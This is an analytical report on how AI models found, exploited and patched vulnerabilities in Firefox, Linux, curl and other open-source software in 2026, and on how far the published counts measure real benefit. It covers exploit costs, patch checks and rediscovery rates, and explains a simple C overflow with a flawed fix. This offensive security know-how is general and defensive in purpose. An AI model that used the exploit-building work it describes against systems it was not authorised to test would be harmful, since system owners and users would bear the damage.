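Firefox is a good test case because AI developers searched it for flaws repeatedly in 2026 and its maker, Mozilla, judged the results. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, using Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks early that year. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic supplied tests that reproduced the bugs, which Mozilla's engineers validated and fixed in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement that Feedbagel reposted in *Mozilla Fixes Firefox Security Bugs Found by Anthropic's AI-Assisted Red Team*.

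Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. The model wrote an exploit for one of them, CVE-2026-2796. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains the exploit in detail. Mozilla had patched the flaw by then.

For Firefox 150, released in April, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as over ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. However, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), a bulletin from the day of the release, lists only 41 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's cataloguing probably explains much of the gap. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mozilla used to group memory-safety bugs found by its own staff under a single CVE, but has since begun to list each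 one separately.

In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had been used to find another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. Testing with the model also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously thought. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said the 81 flaws had remained after "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

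Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, partly supports the claim. It credits 41 of 167 vulnerabilities to OpenAI, 34 of them under the name Codex Security, and Mozilla rated all 41 high. The credits don't mention GPT-6 Cyber, so it is unclear how many of the 41 are among the 81. None of the 41 lets an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla staff reported 12 of the 13 sandbox-escape flaws.

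It is tempting to read 22, 271 and 81 as scores for three models, but much else changed between the searches:

- **The people:** Anthropic's researchers brought the first set of findings to Mozilla. Mozilla, which knows its own code best, found the second set itself, and OpenAI's researchers found the third.
- **The count:** the first total includes flaws that Mozilla rated below high, and the third does not. Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity for the 271.
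- **The code:** each search came after Mozilla had fixed the earlier findings, so the easier flaws were probably gone by November. Mozilla had also added new code in the meantime.
- **The effort:** Anthropic's first search took two weeks. The developers' accounts give no comparable figures for the time or computing power spent on the other two.

The increase from 22 to 271 is large enough that Mythos Preview was very likely better at finding flaws, but how much of the increase came from the model is unknown. The 81 flaws are strong evidence that earlier AI searches had missed serious ones. They don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is better than Mythos Preview, which might have found many of the same flaws if Mozilla had run it again on the October code.

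### The cost of finding and confirming

OpenAI's Linux searches allow a fairer comparison. Using the same research harness, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits in July and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 in October, which OpenAI describes as a more than fivefold improvement. But the July run cost $513,690 and the October run cost $1,213,430, so the cost per exploit fell by a factor of 2.4, from about $3,090 to about $1,280. This may understate the newer model's advantage, because the kernel had been repaired for three more months and later flaws tend to be harder to find.

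The October total comes to about $700 for each of the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities, though it also covers work on exploits and patches. OpenAI compared its spending with prizes at hacking competitions, where a Linux exploit of this kind has earned $20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller attempt on a version of Linux with less code exposed to attack produced 21 exploits for about $32,936, or nearly $1,570 each. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, which found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, though not all of these are comparable to working exploits.

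OpenAI's figures include only API credits, the price of using the model, and leave out the wages of the researchers who reviewed each exploit before reporting it. OpenAI calls the figures a ceiling because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper, which is plausible for computing costs. But a defender also has to pay for review of every flaw it reports, while an attacker can stop at the first exploit that works.

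## How AI agents write and test fixes

A confirmed flaw remains dangerous until someone changes the code. Finding flaws used to be the hard part, but defenders now know of more flaws than they can repair. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) calls patching the new bottleneck. Wolf and Cochran (2026) argue similarly in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, after a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. AI developers have therefore built agents that write patches as well as reports.

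A good patch blocks every way of exploiting the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working as before, but it is easy to write a patch that appears to do both when it does neither.

### Why stopping a crash is not enough

Suppose a program stores a user's name and later sends it back:

```c
char name[16];
size_t name_len;

int save_name(const char *input, size_t n) {
    name_len = n;
    memcpy(name, input, n);
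    return 0;
}

void send_name(void) {
    send_bytes(name, name_len);
}
```

The program sets aside 16 bytes for the name but copies as many as the user supplies. If someone enters a 40-byte name, `save_name` overwrites the next 24 bytes of memory and the program may crash. An agent that looks only at the crash might limit the copy to 16 bytes:

```c
memcpy(name, input, n > 16 ? 16 : n);
```

This stops the overflow, but `name_len` is still 40, so `send_name` sends the 16 stored bytes and the 24 that follow them in memory. Those 24 bytes held the attacker's own input before the patch, but now they hold whatever the program keeps there, which might be another user's password, so the patch has replaced one vulnerability with another. It also shortens long names without warning, so the program can no longer tell apart two users whose names begin with the same 16 characters.

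A sound patch rejects names longer than 16 characters before the program stores anything, with `if (n > 16) return -1;` as the first line of `save_name`. If the agent wrote `>=` instead of `>`, the patch would still close the flaw but would also reject valid names of exactly 16 characters.

A patching agent needs several kinds of check. Running the original 40-byte input through `save_name` again would not reveal either mistake, because the overflow is gone in every version. A fuzzer could expose the leak if it also called `send_name`. A regression test, which checks that existing features still work, would catch the `>=` mistake only if it included a 16-character name.

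### How CodeMender repairs a flaw

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent, first looks for the cause of the flaw, which may be far from the code that crashed. Popa and Flynn describe a case in which the crash report showed a buffer overflow. Using a debugger and a code search tool, the agent traced the error to code that reads XML, a text format in which elements sit inside other elements. The program tracked those elements incorrectly. The final patch changed only a few lines, but someone working from the crash report alone could easily have changed the wrong code.

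The agent then edits the code and checks the result. CodeMender's tools include static analysis, dynamic analysis (observing the program as it runs), differential testing (comparing how two versions of a program behave on the same input), fuzzing, and SMT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A solver can sometimes show that no input could cause a particular error, which a fuzzer cannot establish by failing to find such an input.

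A language model acting as a critic also compares the original and modified code to check whether the change broke any features. If the critic finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch. The critic is useful because a patch should change the program's behaviour on malicious input, and differential testing alone does not distinguish intended differences from accidental ones. However, the critic may make the same mistake that led the first model to write a bad patch.

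When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, its researchers were reviewing every patch the agent wrote before submitting it. Over the first six months, they got 72 security fixes into open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This is good evidence that CodeMender, with expert review, can produce patches that outside maintainers accept.

Popa and Flynn do not give CodeMender's success rate, including how many patches failed the automatic checks, how many the researchers rejected or rewrote, or how many the maintainers turned down. If the researchers discarded ten patches for every one they submitted, CodeMender would be much less useful to a project without Google's staff than if they discarded one in ten.

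Patch the Planet is OpenAI's repair project with Trail of Bits. An undated count from OpenAI lists 661 patches produced, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or 69%. The other 203 may include patches still awaiting a decision, so the rejection rate may be lower than 31%. The 69% also doesn't measure the models alone, because Trail of Bits engineers check every finding by hand and develop the patches with the models' help, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

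### Removing a whole class of flaw

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a particular flaw in it. Google tried this on parts of libwebp, the image library that attackers had used to break into iPhones. The agent added annotations that specify how much memory each pointer may use. With the `-fbounds-safety` option, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, uses these annotations to add checks that stop the program from reading or writing outside those limits.

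The agent has to make the annotations consistent with the surrounding code. In one example, the compiler rejected a change and the agent corrected it. In another, the critic model flagged a modified function as no longer doing the same job as the original, and the agent revised the function. Popa and Flynn say that the annotations would have made the old libwebp flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts, unexploitable "forever".

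This is probably a better use of patching agents than repairing flaws one at a time. The same check also blocks unknown flaws, so defenders don't have to find them before attackers do. But the protection covers only the annotated code, and only in copies built with a compiler that supports the option. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of error, such as a missing password check. And although stopping the program keeps an attacker from taking control, the shutdown may itself be serious if the program runs a hospital system.

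Google has since said that CodeMender also translates older code into memory-safe languages, which prevent many such errors by design, according to The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform*. A translation changes far more code than an annotation does, so more could go wrong and a reviewer has more to read.

### CodeMender as a product

In July 2026 Google opened a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers. The agent now builds an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real before it writes a patch, then uses a model to check that the patch has not broken anything else. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), the developer sees the proposed changes and must approve them before they reach the project's code. Google also trained a model for this work. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*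 (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presents it as a quick way to find, validate and patch flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use the model at first.

Google's claims about the product are stronger on speed than on patch quality. In November, when CodeMender was still in preview, Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) quoted an executive at the defence company Thales who said it could cut the time to discover vulnerabilities by over 95%. This is a customer's early estimate and does not cover repair. The figure of 72 fixes dates from the research project, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* repeated it when it covered the July release. The Decoder had noted in May that the reliability of the automatic patches in real use was unclear.

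OpenAI's Codex Security also writes a patch and then verifies it. By June 2026, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic process had judged over 500,000 to be fixed, according to OpenAI. The reliability of the second number depends on the accuracy of that process, which OpenAI's announcement does not explain. In the example with the name, a tool that checked only for the unsafe copy would have marked the leaking version as fixed.

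### Tests in which somebody else judged the patches

The largest public contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real open-source software. Together the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, or 61% of those planted, compared with 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and patched 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

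Those totals combine all seven systems, and no single system did as well. But the contest was a strong demonstration for its time, because a machine had to do the whole job. Current products and programmes have also drawn on its results. Taesoo Kim of Microsoft's MDASH led the winning team, and Trail of Bits came second.

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark from a group led by Stanford researchers, tested AI agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. A patch succeeded if a known exploit stopped working and the system still passed its checks. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Both agents were better at repair than at attack, which appears to favor defenders, but the patching rates depend on how the benchmark defines success. The patches had to defeat only the exploits the researchers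 already had, and an attacker can write another.

Meta's AutoPatchBench set a stricter standard. It contains 136 flaws that fuzzers had found in C and C++ programs. Meta rebuilt each patched program and reran the input that had caused the crash, then fuzzed the program again and compared its behaviour with that of the maintainers' repaired version. Many patches that stopped the original crash failed the later checks. Comparison with a human patch can reveal changes in behaviour that never cause a crash, but it is possible only for flaws that somebody has already fixed.

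Those models are now well out of date, and a newer test from summer 2026 gave a much less encouraging result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. Both models had the looser restrictions their developers give to vetted security professionals, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

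The researchers had the model write a patch in a single attempt, revise it with feedback from a validator, or explore the code freely. They also varied the instructions, sometimes giving the model incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour.

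Both models had a low success rate across all these conditions. They often closed some of the vulnerable routes and left others open, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but did not remove the cause. Sometimes they subtly changed how the program behaved. Bressers (2026) puts the failure rate at half in the title of an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

This is consistent with the 90% on BountyBench. A patch that closes one of three attack routes can pass a test that tries only that route, but it would fail under the rule used by Mierczuk and colleagues. Their stricter rule is closer to what users need, because an attacker will look for any route left open. The flaws in the newer test were also unusually difficult, while BountyBench did not set out to include only hard ones.

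### Do generated patches add new flaws?

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair pipelines are currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known flaws. If this were generally true, a company that installed such patches without review would make its software worse.

There are good reasons to doubt that it holds so broadly. All three researchers work for 1Password, a security software company that had something to gain from a striking result, and this was its new research team's first project. Before starting, the researchers expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The sample is a more serious problem, because six vulnerabilities chosen for their complexity can show how models fail but not how often they would fail on an ordinary missing length check. The average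 also includes the cases in which the researchers supplied poor information, which a careful team would try to avoid.

The kinds of fault they found are still believable, partly because Meta's stricter tests had found similar ones. They also released their testing framework, so others can repeat the work with newer models. OpenAI has the opposite interest, but it makes a milder version of the same point about its Linux patches. According to Mediafax's *Studiu OpenAI. Un sistem de inteligență artificială identifică aproape 1.000 de vulnerabilități*, the company wants specialists to validate the patches, some of which may need adjusting so they do not slow the system or disrupt other components.

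The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites 1Password and Veracode as evidence that generated patches can introduce new risks. Veracode's figure, that roughly 44% of tasks introduced a security risk, concerns AI code generation in general, which makes it less relevant to patches. Repairing a known flaw is a different task from writing a new feature, and a model making a repair can at least test its work against the flaw. Veracode also sells tools for finding insecure code, so it benefits if customers distrust what models write.

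The Linux kernel provides some evidence from people who sell neither models nor scanners. In November 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that AI fixes had driven much of that week's update. Most of the changes were one or two lines long. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes were arriving faster than bug reports in one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter. Torvalds thought most other parts had not reached that point. He was cautious even about the good news, which he said "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

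Kernel maintainers apply the same quality control to these patches as to any others, so the accepted ones have passed a demanding review. The number of accepted fixes doesn't show how many bad ones the maintainers had to read first, and they may have missed mistakes in the ones they accepted. Still, the accepted fixes make it hard to believe that generated patches are mostly harmful when skilled people check them. 1Password's researchers also recommend using models under the supervision of engineers who know the code, so the dispute is mainly about what happens without those engineers.

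### Did OpenAI produce 948 exploits or 948 patches?

AI agents produced both exploits and patches in their October search of the Linux kernel. Press accounts of the search differ mainly because they cover different parts of the process. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) focuses on the exploits, as did CyberScoop, while the TechCrunch article *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* (Fernholz) focuses on the patches.

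Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains that OpenAI reached 948 by grouping its working exploits by candidate patch, so exploits that shared a patch counted as one case. Each case had at least one working exploit and a proposed fix. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that found and validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. TechCrunch's phrase "potential issues" is too weak for vulnerabilities with working exploits.

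The kernel's developers had patched only 61 of the 948 flaws when OpenAI finished its analysis, and another 43 had patches in staging, the step before a change enters the main code, according to Help Net Security. By early November OpenAI had sent out hundreds of reports and patches, with more to follow. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities OpenAI announced, but saying that all 948 have been patched is too strong. The 61 patched flaws are also weak evidence for the quality of OpenAI's patches, because other people already knew about those flaws and may have written the fixes themselves.

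OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and instructions on how to write a good patch. In a description quoted by TechRadar, OpenAI says it told the model to run static checks, follow the style of nearby code and search for variants of the flaw, so that the patch would be complete. The search for variants addresses one of the main failures in 1Password's tests, where models repaired one vulnerable route and overlooked another. Neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security reports how many patches OpenAI's reviewers had to correct or discard, so their coverage doesn't show whether the search worked.

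The reported $1.2 million covers the whole run, so it is not the price of 948 finished repairs, and there is no separate figure for writing patches. ITPro reports that OpenAI considers automated patching "essential" now because models find flaws so quickly. That argument depends more on the cost of a patch that a maintainer can accept without rewriting than on the cost of a first draft.

Because OpenAI grouped the exploits by patch, the total of 948 also depends on how well the agents understood each flaw. One error would be counted as two vulnerabilities if the agents patched two of its symptoms separately, and two errors would be counted as one if a single patch happened to block both.

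## Counting discovered vulnerabilities as a measure of benefit

OpenAI's 948 came from one search of one program. Developers also announce totals for entire bug-finding efforts, which are harder to interpret because a single total may include both a model's guesses and flaws that experts have confirmed and maintainers have fixed. Anthropic publishes the most detail about its totals, so its figures best show how much of a headline count is confirmed when checked.

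### Anthropic's open-source count in May 2026

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 findings. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table shows the status of these 6,202 findings on that date.

| Stage | Findings | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
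| Reviewed | 1,752 | Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic |
| Real | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | A mixture of reviewers, maintainers and the model |
| Patched | 75 | The maintainers |

The reviewers had checked only 28% of the 6,202 findings. They confirmed 90.6% of the findings they checked as real flaws, but only 62.4% as real and serious. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to the whole list and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is reasonable if the reviewed findings were typical, but they may not have been, because Anthropic sends the more severe findings for review first.

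The 530 reported flaws are not simply a subset of the 1,094, because some maintainers ask for findings without waiting for a review. Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unreviewed findings, of which the model rated 175 high or critical, so about a third of the 530 may rest on the model's own judgement.

The 75 patches amount to 14% of the serious flaws reported and 1.2% of the 6,202. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Two suggested that it would improve later. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for the patch itself. The third was that maintainers were overloaded, which is a problem with repair rather than with the count.

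In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The complaint about patching was premature, since many maintainers had only had the reports for a few weeks. Anthropic had good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the objection about trust was fair, because outsiders couldn't check most of what it had counted.

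### The count in November

On 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates of all severities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone has examined it. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. They had not reviewed the other 83%, so the total mostly measures how many possible vulnerabilities Claude flagged.

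Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or 12% of those reported. May's figure of 75 patches covers only high and critical flaws, so comparing it with the 629 does not show how much repairs had increased.

Most of the reports had not been reviewed by an outside firm. Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, warning that these may contain false positives, and 1,862 after a firm had checked them. The proportions were similar in May, when 1,129 of the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent were unvetted. So the true-positive rate, the share of reviewed reports found to describe real flaws, covers well under half of the reports maintainers have received.

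A patch counts towards the 629 if it came after Anthropic's report, even if the maintainers never replied. The rule is sensible for a programme that has to track hundreds of projects, but it will also count some flaws that the maintainers would have fixed anyway.

### Why the ledger shows fewer fixes

Anthropic publishes a ledger alongside the dashboard, with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, although a matching hash isn't evidence that the flaw is real.

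VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since May. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 217 fixed ones. (A table in the same article gives 1,670 duplicates.) Of the rest, 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 had not yet been sent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

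The ledger lists 217 fixes, about a third of the dashboard's 629. Adding the 217 to the 4,866 other reported flaws gives 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087. The two sources therefore give nearly the same total for findings Anthropic reported, but very different totals for those that maintainers have fixed.

The gap is not new. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found 27 fixed entries in the ledger when Anthropic was citing 88 published advisories. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that in September the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Anthropic's glossary does not explain the difference. One possibility is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only once its disclosure period ends, while the dashboard counts the patch immediately.

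The figure of 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and organisations usually publish a CVE when a fix is ready. The ledger's slow growth is misleading for the same reason. VulnCheck emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November while the list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, which is still small compared with 12,000 but shows that patching had not stalled.

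VulnCheck also treats the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own, and it generally records already known flaws differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and also concluded that some of the criticism depends on a reading the figures do not support.

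More than a fifth of the ledger's entries were duplicates. After Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, three of its November totals were lower than October's, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Nobody outside the company can tell how many duplicates remain among the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed.

### What a true-positive rate measures

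Anthropic's true-positive rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. VulnCheck finds this odd because withdrawals and duplicates were also rising. Both can be true because the rate is defined generously. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) points out that the rate covers only reviewed findings, and that it counts as true positives flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because, for instance, no attacker could reach the code.

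The case of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, shows how much the definition matters. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes his team's verdicts on the reports it receives. In late October 2026 the project signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source code and leaves the maintainers to judge the findings. On 5 November the project received one email reporting 45 vulnerabilities.

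In Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team's initial verdicts on the 45 were:

- **Five were vulnerabilities**, all of low severity. Anthropic had rated one of them medium.
- **36 were "just bugs"**, meaning real mistakes with no security consequence worth the name.
- **Three were not bugs at all.**
- **One was completely wrong.** It recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

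Anthropic's true-positive rate was 91% (41 of 45 reports), close to the rate on its dashboard, if any report of a real mistake in the code counts. The rate falls to 11% if only vulnerabilities by the maintainers' own standards count. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Some of the gap comes from curl's own rules. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that the team gives the label NONE both to bugs with no security risk and to those whose risk is too small to count as low. It has been gradually raising the bar for a low rating, so it would probably have accepted more of the 45 a year ago. Even so, ordinary reporters did better. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of Anthropic's. (Press coverage of VulnCheck's article gives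 an interim result, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports.)

An earlier scan did no better at finding security flaws. In May someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one and rated it low severity. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. But DIGIT notes that Stenberg has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant vulnerability that curl fixed in October.

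ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, carried out the review that OpenAI cited to NATO. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether "confirmed" meant that an issue was genuine or that it was a vulnerability by a standard as strict as curl's. If it meant only that the issue was genuine, the result hardly differs from curl's comparable figure of 91%. If maintainers applied the stricter standard, the reports in the EU review were far better than those curl received. Maintainers may well have assessed the clearest reports first, which would have raised the confirmation rate.

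I don't expect curl's 11% to hold for every project. People have tested and audited curl unusually thoroughly, and they had already run other AI tools on its code before Anthropic's service scanned it. A neglected project probably has more serious flaws left for a model to find.

### Who decides that a flaw is serious

The severity figures have the same weakness. Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with the outside firms' ratings for 1,868 findings in the ledger, and 88% match exactly. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical.

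That looks like a big improvement on May, when reviewers confirmed 62.4% as serious, but much of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic selected the findings. May's figure covered everything the firms had reviewed, including false alarms, whereas the November comparison covers only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to those that reviewers have confirmed as serious.

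Maintainers, who know how people use their software, give lower severity ratings than Claude does. In September Garrity looked at the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers apply rules Claude has no access to. That is a good reason for the ratings to differ, but a count of "high- or critical-severity" flaws could still shrink by almost half when the people responsible for the software do the rating.

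### Totals from partners and customers

The largest number in Anthropic's announcements comes from its Glasswing partners, which the company said in October had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic separately listed another 5,500 from its own open-source scanning and said that more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated critical or high.

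The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered. Anthropic infers that the true impact is "at least five times higher". CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* repeats the estimate, but neither gives a calculation for it. The multiplier would be reasonable if the partners who answered resembled those who did not, but companies with thousands of findings may have been more willing to reply.

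It is also unclear what "verified" means here. Each partner examines its own software, and there is no public list of the results. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, gave one of the few detailed accounts. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false positives than its team expected from human testers. If other partners also counted bugs, the 129,000 includes many that the curl project would mark NONE. Two partners could also each count the same flaw if they both use the library that contains it.

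The partners' work may be the most valuable part of the programme. As Cornelißen notes, when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears on the dashboard. The 629 open-source patches therefore do not cover everything Glasswing has achieved. But the 129,000 figure counts flaws found, and Anthropic has not published how many of them have been repaired.

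Anthropic does report repairs for its scanning product, Claude Security. Customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. This number is far smaller than 129,000 but is a closer measure of benefit, especially where the customer runs the repaired code on its own servers and doesn't need outside users to install the patch. However, Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity, and the customers were repairing their own code, which is often private and so harder for attackers to study. OpenAI reports a larger count for Codex Security, more than 70,000 fixed findings, but these can include anything the tool flagged and a customer changed.

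### Estimating the attacks averted

A repair prevents an attack only if users install it and an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. A rough estimate for one year multiplies three quantities:

**attacks averted = flaws fixed × share of systems updated × chance that an attacker would have found the same flaw**

Maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws by May. We can suppose that half of the affected systems installed the patches, which is a guess but a plausible one. In an ENISA survey covered in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45% of the companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

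The third quantity is the rediscovery rate. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. With that rate, the result is 75 × 0.5 × 0.057, or about 2. With a rate of 50%, it would be about 19.

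The table repeats the calculation for the two November counts of fixes, assuming in each case that half of systems have been updated. The rates of 15% and 20% are the ends of the range that *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated for the share of vulnerabilities that someone else independently discovers within a year. The paper studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as browsers and Android.

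| Yearly rediscovery rate | 75 fixes (May, serious flaws) | 217 fixes (ledger, November) | 629 fixes (dashboard, November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 15% | 6 | 16 | 47 |
| 20% | 8 | 22 | 63 |
| 50% | 19 | 54 | 157 |

The calculation does not use the 37,966 candidates. Its result varies by a factor of three depending on whether maintainers have made 217 fixes or 629, which is disputed, and by a factor of nine depending on the rediscovery rate chosen. Developers publish exact counts of flaws but almost nothing about the rediscovery rate.

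The results are counts of the flaws that an attacker would have found, scaled down by the share of systems that the patch protects, not counts of attacks. One such flaw could let criminals into thousands of companies, while another might never be used, as seems to be true of most known flaws.

### How likely is rediscovery now?

Both 2017 estimates predate AI agents that can search code, and neither directly measures what attackers find. RAND's researchers could see a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so they would have missed an attacker who found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues relied on records of reported flaws.

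Recent evidence suggests the rate is now higher. In OpenAI's Linux search, other people knew of 38% of the flaws by the end of the analysis. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks somebody else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same bugs if curl had not asked for the scan. None of this evidence gives a yearly rate for attackers, so the 50% in the table is an illustration, not an estimate.

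Frequent rediscovery also weakens the case for any one programme. If Anthropic had not found a flaw, another defender might have found it before any attacker did, and it would have been fixed anyway. The formula should therefore use the chance that an attacker would have been next to find the flaw. For curl, which volunteers and several AI tools search constantly, that chance may be quite low even though rediscovery is common.

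The number of attacks averted also depends on the period considered. At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody rediscovers a flaw within ten years is about 44%, assuming the rate stays constant. If the software remained in use for that long and the share of updated systems stayed at half, the 75 fixes would avert about 17 attacks instead of 2. Old flaws in long-lived software can therefore be worth fixing even at RAND's low rediscovery rate.

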